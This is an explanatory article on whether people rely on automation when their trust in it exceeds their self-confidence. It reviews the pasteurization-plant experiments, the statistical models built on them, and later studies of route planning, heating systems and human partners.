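# Trust relative to self-confidence as a predictor of reliance on automation

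## What trust, self-confidence and reliance mean, and how they are compared

Automation is technology that takes over work a person would otherwise do, such as selecting data, making decisions or controlling a process. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long tried to predict when people who are free to use automation will use it. One answer is that people hand a task to the machine when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task, and otherwise do it themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray gave this idea its present form in the early 1990s, in experiments with operators of a simulated pasteurization plant. Others have since tested it on tasks ranging from route planning to taking advice from AI.

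People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work cites, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automatic navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave these failures their usual names. Misuse is relying on automation when one would do better without it, and disuse is failing to rely on it when it would do better.

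### Two states of mind and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or a person. Both conditions are necessary because an operator who could predict everything a controller would do, or who had nothing to lose if it failed, would not need to trust it. Experimenters therefore put something at stake. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) mention performance bonuses for running a pasteurization plant and the risk of a simulated attack on a convoy whose route an automatic aid had planned.

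Other authors have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse trust with everything else that leads people to act. They prefer a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who has watched a pump controller hold the right flow for twenty batches might believe that it works (a belief), feel able to count on it (an attitude), intend to leave it on for the next batch (an intention) and then leave it on (a behaviour). Any step may fail to lead to the next. Operators who trust a controller and intend to use it may lack the time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

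In this scheme, trust is an attitude based on beliefs about what the machine can do. For most of the studies, the distinction between belief and attitude matters less than the distinction between both of them and behaviour. Questionnaires record what people think and feel about a machine, while logs of switching and accepting record what they do with it, a division that Kohn and colleagues also draw. A researcher who infers trust from use cannot then test whether trust predicts use, because it would do so by definition.

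Self-confidence here means a person's belief in their own ability to do one particular task without the automation, not a general trait. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe it as a state that changes from moment to moment, and contrast it with self-efficacy, which they treat as a lasting feature of personality. Studies use these labels inconsistently, so the wording of a question is a better guide to what it measured than its label. For example, Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, used "self-efficacy" for a rating from 0 to 100 of how certain people were that they could do the experimental task unaided, which is self-confidence in the sense used here.

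Reliance is the behaviour of handing a task to automation or acting on its advice. It is simplest with discretionary automation, which the person may switch on or off. An alarm or decision aid that is always present has no such switch, so researchers must look at whether people follow its recommendations. Patton calls this behaviour "dependence", because alarm researchers reserve "reliance" for doing nothing while the alarm is silent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes a further distinction that matters for chatbots, between consulting an AI system (asking it for ideas, then editing or discarding them) and delegating to it (letting its answer stand). Lee and See treat reliance as either on or off for simplicity, but acknowledge that in practice it comes in degrees.

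### The comparison hypothesis and its three versions

Relative trust is a person's trust in the automation (T) minus their self-confidence (C), with both measured on the same scale. According to the comparison hypothesis, people rely on the automation when T − C is positive and work manually when it is negative. Authors interpret this hypothesis in different ways, and evidence that refutes one interpretation may be consistent with another.

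Taken literally, the idea that reliance depends on trust relative to self-confidence is a switching rule. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) states that operators rely on the system whenever their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and go by their own reading of the information whenever it is lower. The rule makes a prediction for every person at every moment, except when the two ratings are equal. An operator who consistently uses a machine despite rating their trust in it below their self-confidence is a counterexample.

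A weaker reading is that people whose trust is higher relative to their self-confidence tend to use automation more. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* puts the hypothesis in this form, with reliance "more likely" when trust exceeds self-confidence. On this reading, people need not switch to automation at the point where the two are equal. Suppose that a hundred operators all have more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine. Under the switching rule none of them will use it, whereas under the tendency those with the smallest gap will use it most, and many of them may use it often. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, people with less trust than self-confidence did not work only by hand. Patton argues that this result makes the comparison an imperfect predictor but does not refute it, a defence that works only if the hypothesis is read as a tendency.

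The hypothesis can also be applied to one person over time. If an operator's trust falls after a fault, or their self-confidence grows with practice, they should shift towards manual control, whatever their initial ratings. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this by tracking the same operators' trust, self-confidence and use of automatic controllers. Gao and Lee later built the hypothesis into a mathematical model in which people update their beliefs about the machine's abilities and their own through experience. Those beliefs affect trust and self-confidence, which in turn influence a preference for automatic or manual control. The operator switches only when this preference passes the threshold for changing to the other mode, so they may not switch if their trust only slightly exceeds their self-confidence.

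Relative trust can correlate with use across people even if neither changes within any one person. For example, some people like machines, rate them highly and use them a lot, so a sample that mixes them with sceptics will show the correlation. Relative trust and use can also change together within each person without being correlated across people. One operator's relative trust may rise from −2 to −1 after a repair, and the operator begins to use the controller more. Another's may fall from +2 to +1 after a fault, and that operator uses it less. Both behave as the within-person version predicts, although the first breaks the switching rule by using the controller while relative trust is still negative. A study that measures relative trust only once per participant cannot detect these changes.

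### How researchers take the ratings

The usual way to compare trust with self-confidence is to ask one question about each and have people answer both on the same numbered scale. Wiczorek and Meyer asked people how much they trusted the system they had worked with, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"), and how confident they were in their decisions, from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("very confident"). They deliberately chose matching single questions. Researchers more often measure trust with a questionnaire of many items and self-confidence by asking people to estimate their own performance, but the resulting scores are hard to subtract from each other.

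The wording differs from study to study. In a simulated warehouse task, Patton measured self-confidence by asking, "How confident are you in your ability to complete this task without automation?" To measure trust, Patton used four questions from Lee and Moray, on how far people could predict the system's behaviour, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope in future, and how much they trusted it overall. In a later experiment, Patton also asked people to compare themselves with the automation directly, by rating their agreement with the statements "I am better than the automation at this task" and "The automation is better than me at this task".

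Computing relative trust takes one subtraction. A person who gives the machine 4 and themselves 3 has a relative trust of +1; with 2 for the machine and 5 for themselves it is −3. On a five-point scale the result can run from −4 to +4. Some authors subtract the other way round, as Patton did in the warehouse experiment, and the sign of every result flips with it. The difference also discards information. Someone who answers 1 and 1 has no faith in either party, someone who answers 5 and 5 has full faith in both, and each gets a zero. (The later discussion of face matching takes up what this does to the statistics.)

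A deeper problem is that the switching rule needs a 4 for trust to mean the same amount as a 4 for self-confidence, and nothing in the method guarantees this. People may rate themselves modestly or machines generously. If this bias is constant, trust and self-confidence are truly equal at a rating difference other than zero, which weakens the rule but leaves both tendencies largely intact. Kohn and colleagues caution more generally that reducing trust to a single rating may miss how it varies with context and over time.

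It also matters when participants are asked about trust. Patton's participants answered the trust questions after choosing whether to switch the automation on, so that the questions would not prompt them to think about trust while choosing. But the choice may then affect their answers. Lee and See point out that people often learn how a machine performs only by relying on it, so those who switch it on and those who do not will have seen different things by the time they rate their trust. Wiczorek and Meyer asked before and after the main block of work with the aid.

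### When relying is the right choice

To judge whether a person *should* rely on the machine, the studies need a benchmark, and the common one is accuracy. By this benchmark, people should use the automation when it is more accurate than they are and otherwise do the task themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer state this in terms of sensitivity, the ability to tell critical events from normal ones. People should work manually if their own sensitivity is higher than the system's and rely on the system if it is lower, even though the system makes mistakes.

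If the automation is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, then over *n* cases the automation makes *n*(1 − *a*) errors on average and the person makes *n*(1 − *h*). Choosing the less accurate of the two adds *n*|*a* − *h*| errors on average.

Suppose an automated system is right 85% of the time, and two operators know this. The first operator is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 90%, so stays manual and makes 25 errors in 100 cases where the machine would have made 15. The 10 extra errors result from disuse. The second is right 90% of the time but believes the figure is 75%, so hands over to the machine, which makes 15 errors where the operator would have made 10. The 5 extra errors result from misuse. Both operators followed the comparison hypothesis and knew how accurate the machine was, so the extra errors came only from misjudging their own accuracy.

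Varying the beliefs shows which mistakes do damage. In every row below the automation is in fact right 85% of the time.

| Operator's real accuracy | Operator's belief about own accuracy | Operator's belief about the automation | Choice | Extra errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 85% | Manual | 10 (disuse) |
| 90% | 75% | 85% | Automation | 5 (misuse) |
| 75% | 75% | 60% | Manual | 10 (disuse) |
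| 90% | 90% | 95% | Automation | 5 (misuse) |
| 75% | 82% | 85% | Automation | 0 |
| 75% | 90% | 95% | Automation | 0 |

Misjudging the machine can do as much harm as misjudging oneself. These errors do no harm, however, if the operator still judges correctly which of the two is better. The operator in the fifth row is overconfident by seven points and still chooses well, and in the last row two errors cancel out.

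Calibration is the match between a belief about ability and the actual ability. Lee and See apply the term to trust, which they call overtrust when it exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when it falls short. The corresponding errors in self-confidence are overconfidence and underconfidence. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person who rates their trust as 4 both for a machine that is right 70% of the time and for one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, and applying the same correction to both ratings would not fix it.

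Misuse and disuse have causes besides bad calibration. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of automatic or manual work as one cause, and failing to notice that there is a choice as another. A person who doesn't notice the choice makes no comparison between automatic and manual work.

The accuracy benchmark is limited because it treats all errors as equally serious, ignores the effort of doing the work, and suits a task that one party does from start to finish. When a person sees the machine's advice case by case, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong would produce better results than either party working alone. Wiczorek and Meyer describe this as the ideal for alarm systems, but report that people with an aid have often done worse than the aid would have done by itself. Some tasks cannot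 be scored at all. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who put health questions to language models, notes that appropriate reliance is hard to define there, and that it depends on people's confidence in their own judgement and the alternatives they have, as well as on trust.

Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs.

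## The pasteurization plant experiments

The researchers who proposed the comparison hypothesis set out to study trust alone, and added self-confidence when trust did not fully explain their operators' behavior. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, traces experimental work on trust in automation to Neville Moray's group in Toronto, particularly Bonnie Muir's doctoral research. Muir published her theory in 1994 and, with Moray, her experiments in 1996. By then John Lee, who wrote his dissertation under Moray at the University of Illinois, had reported experiments that extended hers.

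### Muir's theory and experiments

Muir based her account of trust on research on trust between people, including the work of the sociologist Bernard Barber. Barber treated trust as a set of expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others are technically competent, and that they will meet their responsibilities, which can mean putting someone else's interests before their own. An operator who trusts a pump controller in this sense expects the physics of the plant to stay the same, the controller to hold the right flow, and its designers to have built it for the purpose the operator has in mind.

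Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write Muir's definition as a sum:

trust = expectation of persistence + expectation of competence + expectation of responsibility

The expectations that make up trust may not matter equally. Muir also proposed a regression equation that weights each expectation separately and includes terms that multiply expectations together. In a plain sum, a high opinion of a controller's competence adds the same amount of trust whatever the operator thinks of its purpose. With the multiplied terms, that opinion may add little trust if the operator suspects that the designers built the controller to save steam even when this harms the milk.

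Muir also drew on work by the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues, which describes how trust changes as two people in a close relationship get to know each other. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) explains how Muir applied this work to machines. Predictability is how consistently the machine behaves in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that the machine will cope with situations in which nobody has seen it work. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

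Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested these ideas in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The plant was semi-automatic, so operators could leave a pump to its automatic controller or set its rate by hand. Muir and Moray varied how well the pump's controller worked and how accurately its display reported what the pump was doing. After each session, operators filled in a questionnaire about trust and its components.

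Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's output, so an operator may lose trust in a controller that is doing its job well. Larger faults lowered trust more. Kelly and colleagues describe the relation between fault size and trust in Muir's data as seemingly exponential.

When a pump had a poor display, Muir and Moray's operators also lost trust in that pump's controller, although it was working properly, but they did not lose trust in a separate pump of the same kind. They distinguished between pumps but did not fully separate two functions of the same pump. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how finely trust distinguishes between a machine's functions and modes. In later studies, a single rating of "the system" may hide differences in trust between parts that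 operators switch on and off separately.

Operators watched automation less closely the more they trusted it. Kelly and colleagues, drawing on a later analysis by Moray, argue that it is rational to check a very reliable machine less often, though this may sound like the beginning of misuse. They also argue that even the best checking schedule will miss some faults.

The theory about the order in which trust develops had less support. Muir and Moray's operators seemed to base their trust on faith first, the reverse of the prediction. Jieun Lee then rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, and later with engineering students only. Dependability was the best predictor of trust for newcomers and, in general, throughout their experience of the plant. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's study,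 published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as failed. The comparison hypothesis does not depend on whether faith or dependability comes first, but the failed replication is a reason for caution about detailed findings from the early plants, including those that nobody has tried to repeat.

Muir and Moray's operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't, so these results gave researchers no reason to ask about self-confidence.

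### The 1992 experiment

Lee and Moray's plant pasteurized orange juice using two pumps and a heater. The operator could set each to automatic or manual control, which gave eight combinations. An operator who distrusted one pump controller could run that pump by hand and leave the other settings unchanged.

Gao and Lee describe a later version of the simulator, Pasteurizer II, in which operators controlled the feedstock pump rate, the steam pump rate and the heater setting. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recirculating it. Pumping faster increased output but gave the juice less time to heat up, while pumping too slowly risked burning it. The simulator used realistic heat transfer equations, with time lags and feedback loops like those in real plants. An operator who turned up the heater would see the effect only some time later, and might by then have turned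 it up again. Manual control therefore took skill, and people had good reason to differ in how confident they were in their own ability.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the procedure of the 1992 experiment. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, Lee and Moray introduced faults that stopped a pump from responding accurately. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. These repeated ratings were the main advance over a questionnaire at the end of a session, because they allowed Lee and Moray to see how a fault affected trust on that trial and the ones after it.

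The instructions asked participants to judge the plant by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Muir had adapted the first three dimensions from Rempel. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) objects to the wording because it told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance", which may have led them to tie their trust to performance and ignore other circumstances. If so, the instructions produced some of the link that Lee and Moray found between performance and trust. The objection applies less to their findings about timing, since nothing in the instructions suggested that a fault should still matter several trials later.

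Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and recovered somewhat even while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

Lee and Moray first used a linear regression to predict the trust ratings on each trial from whether a fault occurred on that trial and how well the plant performed, measured as total output divided by total input. Both helped predict trust, but the regression did not account for earlier trials. If the plant performed equally well, it predicted the same trust on a trouble-free trial straight after a fault as on one after thirty trouble-free trials.

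To deal with this, they used a time series model, in which earlier values help to predict later ones. They called the result a "trust transfer function". Engineers use "transfer function" for a rule that turns a series of inputs, here performance and faults, into a series of outputs, here trust ratings. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give it as:

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

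Here *T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance and *F* marks whether a fault occurred. The weights *A*₁ and *A*₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The φ terms set how much the previous trial counts, and *a*(*t*) is random noise. Models of this kind are called autoregressive moving average vector (ARMAV) models.

The term φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) gives trust its inertia. The table shows how far trust is below its normal level after a fault that takes 2 points off trust (*A*₂ = −2), if φ₁ is 0.5, φ₃ is zero and performance does not change. The value of 0.5 is realistic, as Gao and Lee took the same figure for the inertia of trust from an earlier study with similar tasks. The other numbers are invented.

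| Trial, counting from the start of the fault | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −3.75 |
| 5 | −0.13 | −3.88 |

The pump in the middle column works again from the second trial, but the operator's trust takes several trials to return. Lee found this pattern in the first experiment of his dissertation, where the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials. Kelly and colleagues conclude from such models that operators start with a certain level of trust, and that afterward only their one or two most recent experiences matter. This is a fair simplification. Older experiences never drop out of the equation, but with φ₁ at 0.5, an event from four trials ago has only a sixteenth of its original effect.

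In the right-hand column, trust keeps falling as long as the fault lasts, which does not match what Jieun Lee describes. In a linear model, a continuous fault has the same effect as a series of one-trial faults added together. If each of these lowers trust for a while and never raises it, the total drop can only grow. Any recovery during a continuing fault must therefore come from the performance terms, for instance because operators learn to work around a bad pump and restore output. If this is right, operators regained some trust because the plant was producing juice again, even though the pump was still as faulty.

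Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular quantities, and that it applies only where measures of performance and faults like those in this plant are available. The equation is also in some tension with Muir's results, because *F* records only whether there was a fault, while her operators responded to how large it was.

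### Why trust was not enough

The transfer function predicts what operators say about the plant. Lee and Moray also wanted to predict whether operators would run it by hand, but trust alone was not enough to predict this. After examining the operators' responses to the faults in detail, they proposed that the choice depended on both trust in the automatic controllers and self-confidence in manual control.

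In a hypothetical case, two operators' trust in a pump controller falls from 8 to 5 after a fault. One rates their own ability to run the pump at 7 and takes over. The other rates it at 3 and leaves the controller on. Because they trust the controller equally, trust alone could not predict both choices.

The type of fault matters too. A pump that does not deliver its set rate causes trouble under both automatic and manual control, so an operator who takes over and also fails to get the right flow may lose self-confidence as well as trust in the automation. If trust falls from 8 to 5 and self-confidence from 6 to 3, relative trust stays at +2, and the comparison hypothesis predicts no switch. A researcher who had recorded only trust would see it fall with no change in reliance.

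This explanation is useful only if trust and self-confidence sometimes change separately. Kelly and colleagues conclude from the work of Moray's group that they do. In their account, operators lose trust because of what the system does or seems to do, but lose self-confidence because of what happens to them, such as having an accident. Kelly and colleagues add that a change in the system's reliability may also affect self-confidence, depending on how easily operators can distinguish their own influence on the plant from the automation's.

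Lee and Moray had arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, so they needed new data to test it.

### The 1994 test

Lee's dissertation and Lee and Moray's 1994 paper tested whether trust relative to self-confidence predicts reliance on automation. Operators of the pasteurization plant now rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, while Lee recorded how they divided the work between the two. He and Moray described the results with a curve that links relative trust to the use of automatic control and with a time series model.

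The curve is a logit curve, a standard way to relate a number that can take any value to a proportion between 0 and 1. If *D* is relative trust and *p* is the proportion of automatic control, its general form is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bD*))

The constant *b* sets how steep the curve is. The constant *a* moves it left or right, so that *p* is one half when *D* equals −*a*/*b*. The values in the next table are made up to show what each constant does.

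| Relative trust | Shallow curve (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.5) | Steep curve (*a* = 0, *b* = 3) | Shallow curve with a bias towards automation (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | 0% | 27% |
| −2 | 27% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| +2 | 73% | 100% | 88% |
| +4 | 88% | 100% | 95% |

The steep curve is nearly the same as the switching rule, while the shallow curve shows only a tendency to use automation more as trust rises relative to self-confidence. The curve in the last column shows the same tendency but crosses one half at −2, so an operator whose trust and self-confidence ratings are equal uses automation nearly three quarters of the time. A logit curve can therefore fit data that contradict the switching rule, so the fit alone is not evidence for the rule. Support for the rule depends on how steep the fitted curve is and where it crosses one half.

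Logit curves are flat at the ends, so the effect of a given loss of relative trust depends on where the operator started. On the shallow curve without a bias, a drop from 0 to −2 reduces automatic control by 23 percentage points, whereas a drop from +8 to +6 reduces it by only about 3. A fault may therefore change the behaviour of undecided operators but have little effect on those who trusted the automation much more than themselves. Gao and Lee later treated this non-linear relation between trust and reliance as one of the consistent findings their own model had to reproduce.

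A smooth curve for a group can also result from abrupt switching by individuals. Suppose that five operators switch to automatic control when their relative trust reaches −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. Each has a strict threshold, but the share of the group in automatic control rises from 20% to 100% as relative trust rises from −2 to +2. With more operators, the steps would merge into a curve much like a logit curve. In the Pasteurizer II data that Gao and Lee used, people tended to spend either all or none of a trial in automatic control, which suggests that individuals switched more sharply than a group average would show.

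### The time series model

The logit curve ignores the order of events. The time series model takes it into account, as the transfer function had done for trust. As Gao and Lee describe it, the use of automatic control depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on previous use of the automatic control, and on the operator's individual bias. In its simplest form, a model with these ingredients is:

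*U*(*t*) = φ*U*(*t* − 1) + *A*[*T*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)] + *B* + *a*(*t*)

*U*(*t*) is the percentage of trial *t* that a controller spends in automatic mode, and *T* and *C* are trust and self-confidence. *B* is a constant for each operator, higher for those who lean towards automatic control. As before, *a*(*t*) is noise.

An operator with φ = 0.6, *A* = 5 and *B* = 20 (again invented numbers) settles at 75% automatic control while relative trust stays at +2. If a fault then lowers relative trust to −2 and it remains there, use falls to 55% on the next trial, then to 43% and 36%, and eventually to 25%. On the first trial after the fault, the operator still uses the controller more than half the time, although they trust it less than they trust themselves. This violates the switching rule for one trial but agrees with the within-person version of the hypothesis.

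Individual bias causes a more lasting departure from the rule. With *B* at 32 instead of 20, the operator would settle at 55% automatic control with relative trust at −2. Two people can therefore give identical ratings, have the same history of faults and keep behaving differently throughout the experiment. By including the bias term, Lee accepted that relative trust did not fully explain reliance.

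Across the three automatic controllers, the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Compared with always guessing the average level of use, the model's typical error was about 63% as large for the controller it fit worst and about 37% as large for the one it fit best. This is a strong result for a study of people's choices, although the lower figure leaves considerable room for other influences.

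Lee then repeated the experiment with different faults, and the same kind of model again described the operators' use of automation. The biases estimated by the time series analysis also corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. This gave independent support for treating the bias term, *B*, as more than a number chosen to fit each operator's data.

A further experiment in the dissertation examined which information operators used to control the plant. They looked more often at automation they did not trust, consistent with the inverse relation between trust and monitoring that Muir and Moray reported. Lee also calculated how likely operators were to go from one piece of information to another, and found that certain patterns of looking indicated poor performance. This suggests that a record of switching would miss one effect of distrust. An operator who leaves a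 distrusted controller on but keeps checking it counts as relying on it, yet has less attention for the rest of the plant.

### How much the fit owes to relative trust

The percentages apply to the whole model, and relative trust is only one of its three components. Past use could account for much of the fit. If people tend to leave a controller as it was on the previous trial, use on one trial predicts use on the next even without the ratings. The proportion of variance that previous use alone explains is the square of the correlation in use between successive trials. A correlation of 0.78 would yield 61% and one of 0.93 would yield 86.5%, which would match the published range even if trust and self-confidence had no effect.

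Individual bias could also explain most of the variance without any ratings. If half the operators averaged 90% automatic control and the other half 10%, and each varied around their average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, knowing which half a person belonged to would explain 94% of the variance. A high figure may therefore show only that operators differed from each other and were consistent, not that they compared their trust with their self-confidence.

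Counting only what relative trust adds on the current trial understates its effect, however, because past use is partly the result of past relative trust. For the invented operator with φ = 0.6 and *A* = 5, the fall of 4 points in relative trust reduces automatic control by 20 percentage points on the first trial and by 50 eventually. The other 30 points come through the term for previous use, so an analysis that attributed that term to habit would miss them. A fairer test is to fit the model with and without relative trust and compare how well the two versions predict trials not used in the fitting. A comparison with a version that uses trust alone in place of relative trust would also show what self-confidence contributes.

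The plant experiments also provide limited evidence because they followed only a few operators, though each completed many trials, which suits the study of change within a person. If an operator's use of the automation repeatedly falls after relative trust falls and recovers as relative trust recovers, a few such operators are enough to show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Ten operators with fifty trials each would produce 500 data points, but a claim about operators in general would still rest on ten people. Each operator's trials are also not independent. If the correlation between successive trials is 0.8, fifty trials carry about as much information about an operator's average as five or six independent ones.

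As in Patton's warehouse experiment, ratings that people give after acting may partly reflect what they did. An operator who has just run a pump well by hand for a whole trial may report more self-confidence because of it. The clearest evidence for the hypothesis would be ratings from one trial that predict a *change* in use on the next.

Gao and Lee report that operators in this task tended to favour automatic control, so a typical operator probably switched between automatic and manual control at a relative trust below zero, rather than at zero as the switching rule requires. Part of this preference may have come from Pasteurizer II itself, which began every trial in automatic mode and stayed there unless the operator changed it. An operator who did nothing, without ever comparing the machine with themselves, would therefore appear biased towards automation in the data.

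Gao and Lee describe the time series and regression models of this period as primarily statistical models fitted to data. The models summarise past behaviour in a particular plant, and using them for a different task would require estimating the weights again. The replication in Lee's dissertation showed that the same form of model could account for behaviour with new faults, but not that relative trust would predict choices outside the pasteurization plant, where people might have less practice at the task or fewer chances to learn how good they were at it.

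## Early tests on route planning and other tasks

Between 1995 and 2003, four studies extended Lee and Moray's original experiments on the comparison hypothesis. Three used new tasks: a computer game, a heating system and a route planner. In the fourth, operators still ran a pasteurization plant, but some of them believed they were handing control of a pump to another person.

### Self-confidence and actual skill

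Victor Riley, then at the engineering company Honeywell, used a simple computer game. The participants were students and airline pilots. They sorted characters into letters and digits while also correcting a marker that kept drifting off target, and they could hand the sorting to an automatic aid whenever they liked. The game didn't resemble any real job, so nobody had relevant training, although the pilots were used to working with automation.

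According to Patton's summary of Riley's 1995 results, people who were more confident in their ability to do the task by hand used the automation less, as the comparison hypothesis predicts. Their accuracy by hand did not correlate with how much they used the automation, and their confidence was a poor indicator of their competence.

These results fit together if skill affects use only through self-confidence. Suppose accuracy correlates with self-confidence at 0.2, and self-confidence correlates with automation use at −0.5. The correlation between accuracy and use would then be their product, −0.1. A researcher would need almost 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Riley's null result therefore does not rule out a weak effect of skill, but the people who would have gained most from the aid were not much more likely to switch it on.

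Patton suggests that operators struggle to know when to use automation if they cannot tell how much it helps or whether it has failed, and that people often overrate themselves, especially on difficult tasks. Overconfidence could explain Riley's result only if it varied enough from person to person that ranking people by confidence no longer matched ranking them by skill. If everyone overrated their accuracy by ten percentage points, the most skilled people would still be the most confident, and skill would still predict use.

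Students were more self-confident than pilots, trusted the automation less and gave it less of the work. This agrees with the comparison hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because students and pilots differ in many other ways. Riley attributed the difference to the pilots' familiarity with automation, which could lead them to turn it on out of habit. He also found that people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Parasuraman and Riley later concluded that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence use, but that use is difficult to predict because such factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

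### Handing the pump to a person

If people decide whether to delegate by comparing the other party with themselves, it might not matter whether that party is a machine. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested this in two experiments, reported in *The dynamics of trust* (2000). Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could give up control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller took over the pump in both cases. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what participants believed about their partner, not from how well it worked.

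In the first experiment, people in both groups delegated more when they trusted their partner more, and their trust fell quickly when the partner's performance declined. Trust had a weaker effect on delegation among those who thought they had a human partner. If plotted as a logit curve like the one from the plant studies, the curve for a human partner would slope the same way as the curve for a machine but would be flatter.

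In the second experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues asked operators how trustworthy they thought a human partner would find them. Those who expected to be seen as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over control of the pump. This expectation was crucial to how operators shared work with a supposed human partner, but it made no difference when they shared work with automation.

Presumed trustworthiness is a person's belief about someone else's opinion of them, while self-confidence is a belief about their own ability. Having little of either may lead a person to give up control. For example, an operator who ruins a batch because of a hidden fault may still be sure that she can run the pump, but let her partner take over because she expects the partner to blame her. Her trust minus her self-confidence has not changed, so the comparison hypothesis would not explain her choice. A machine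 has no opinion of her, so when she decides whether to rely on one, her self-confidence is the only belief about herself that she needs to weigh.

Trust may have had more influence on delegation to the machine than to a human partner because people think of responsibility as shared with a human partner but as entirely their own when they work with a machine. Operators who will answer for the result whether or not they delegate have more reason to choose whichever seems better at the job, themselves or the machine. However, neither experiment isolated responsibility as the cause.

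### Changing the machine's reliability

Lee and Moray's explanation of their plant data depended on trust and self-confidence varying independently. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) tested this more directly, with a simulated heating system whose pipes could leak or burst. Automation diagnosed the faults, and the operator had to keep the process running while avoiding accidents and unnecessary shutdowns. Moray and colleagues varied how reliable the automatic diagnosis was, whether the person or the automation managed the fault, and how quickly the fault developed.

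The reliability of the diagnosis strongly affected the operators' trust in the automation but not their self-confidence. A change in the machine can therefore shift relative trust by changing trust alone. However, Moray and colleagues did not manipulate the operators' ability in the same way, so the experiment could not show whether changing it would affect trust.

Trust fell at an uneven rate as reliability declined. It seemed to drop steeply once reliability went below about 90%, though studies of other systems put the steep drop at 70% or even 60%. A small fault with unpredictable effects also reduced trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, probably because operators can learn to work around a constant error.

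Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, fitted a model in which trust responds to events with a delay. Trust fell when the automation made an error, but also when the automation was right and the person disagreed with it.

Suppose, for example, that a diagnosis has two possible answers, that the machine is right 95% of the time and the operator 80%, and that their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the machine will be right in 19 of those. An operator who never learns the true answer and always sides with their own judgement will count all 23 as machine errors, when the machine really makes 5. This lowers relative trust for reasons unrelated to the machine's quality, and lowers it more the worse the operator is at the task. Overconfidence can therefore distort both ratings, raising self-confidence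 and lowering trust.

Itoh and colleagues found that trust ratings tended to stay the same if the automation never failed and to change if it was good but imperfect. When the automation took safety actions that the person could not stop, trust held up at 100% reliability but tended to fall when the automation was highly, but not completely, reliable.

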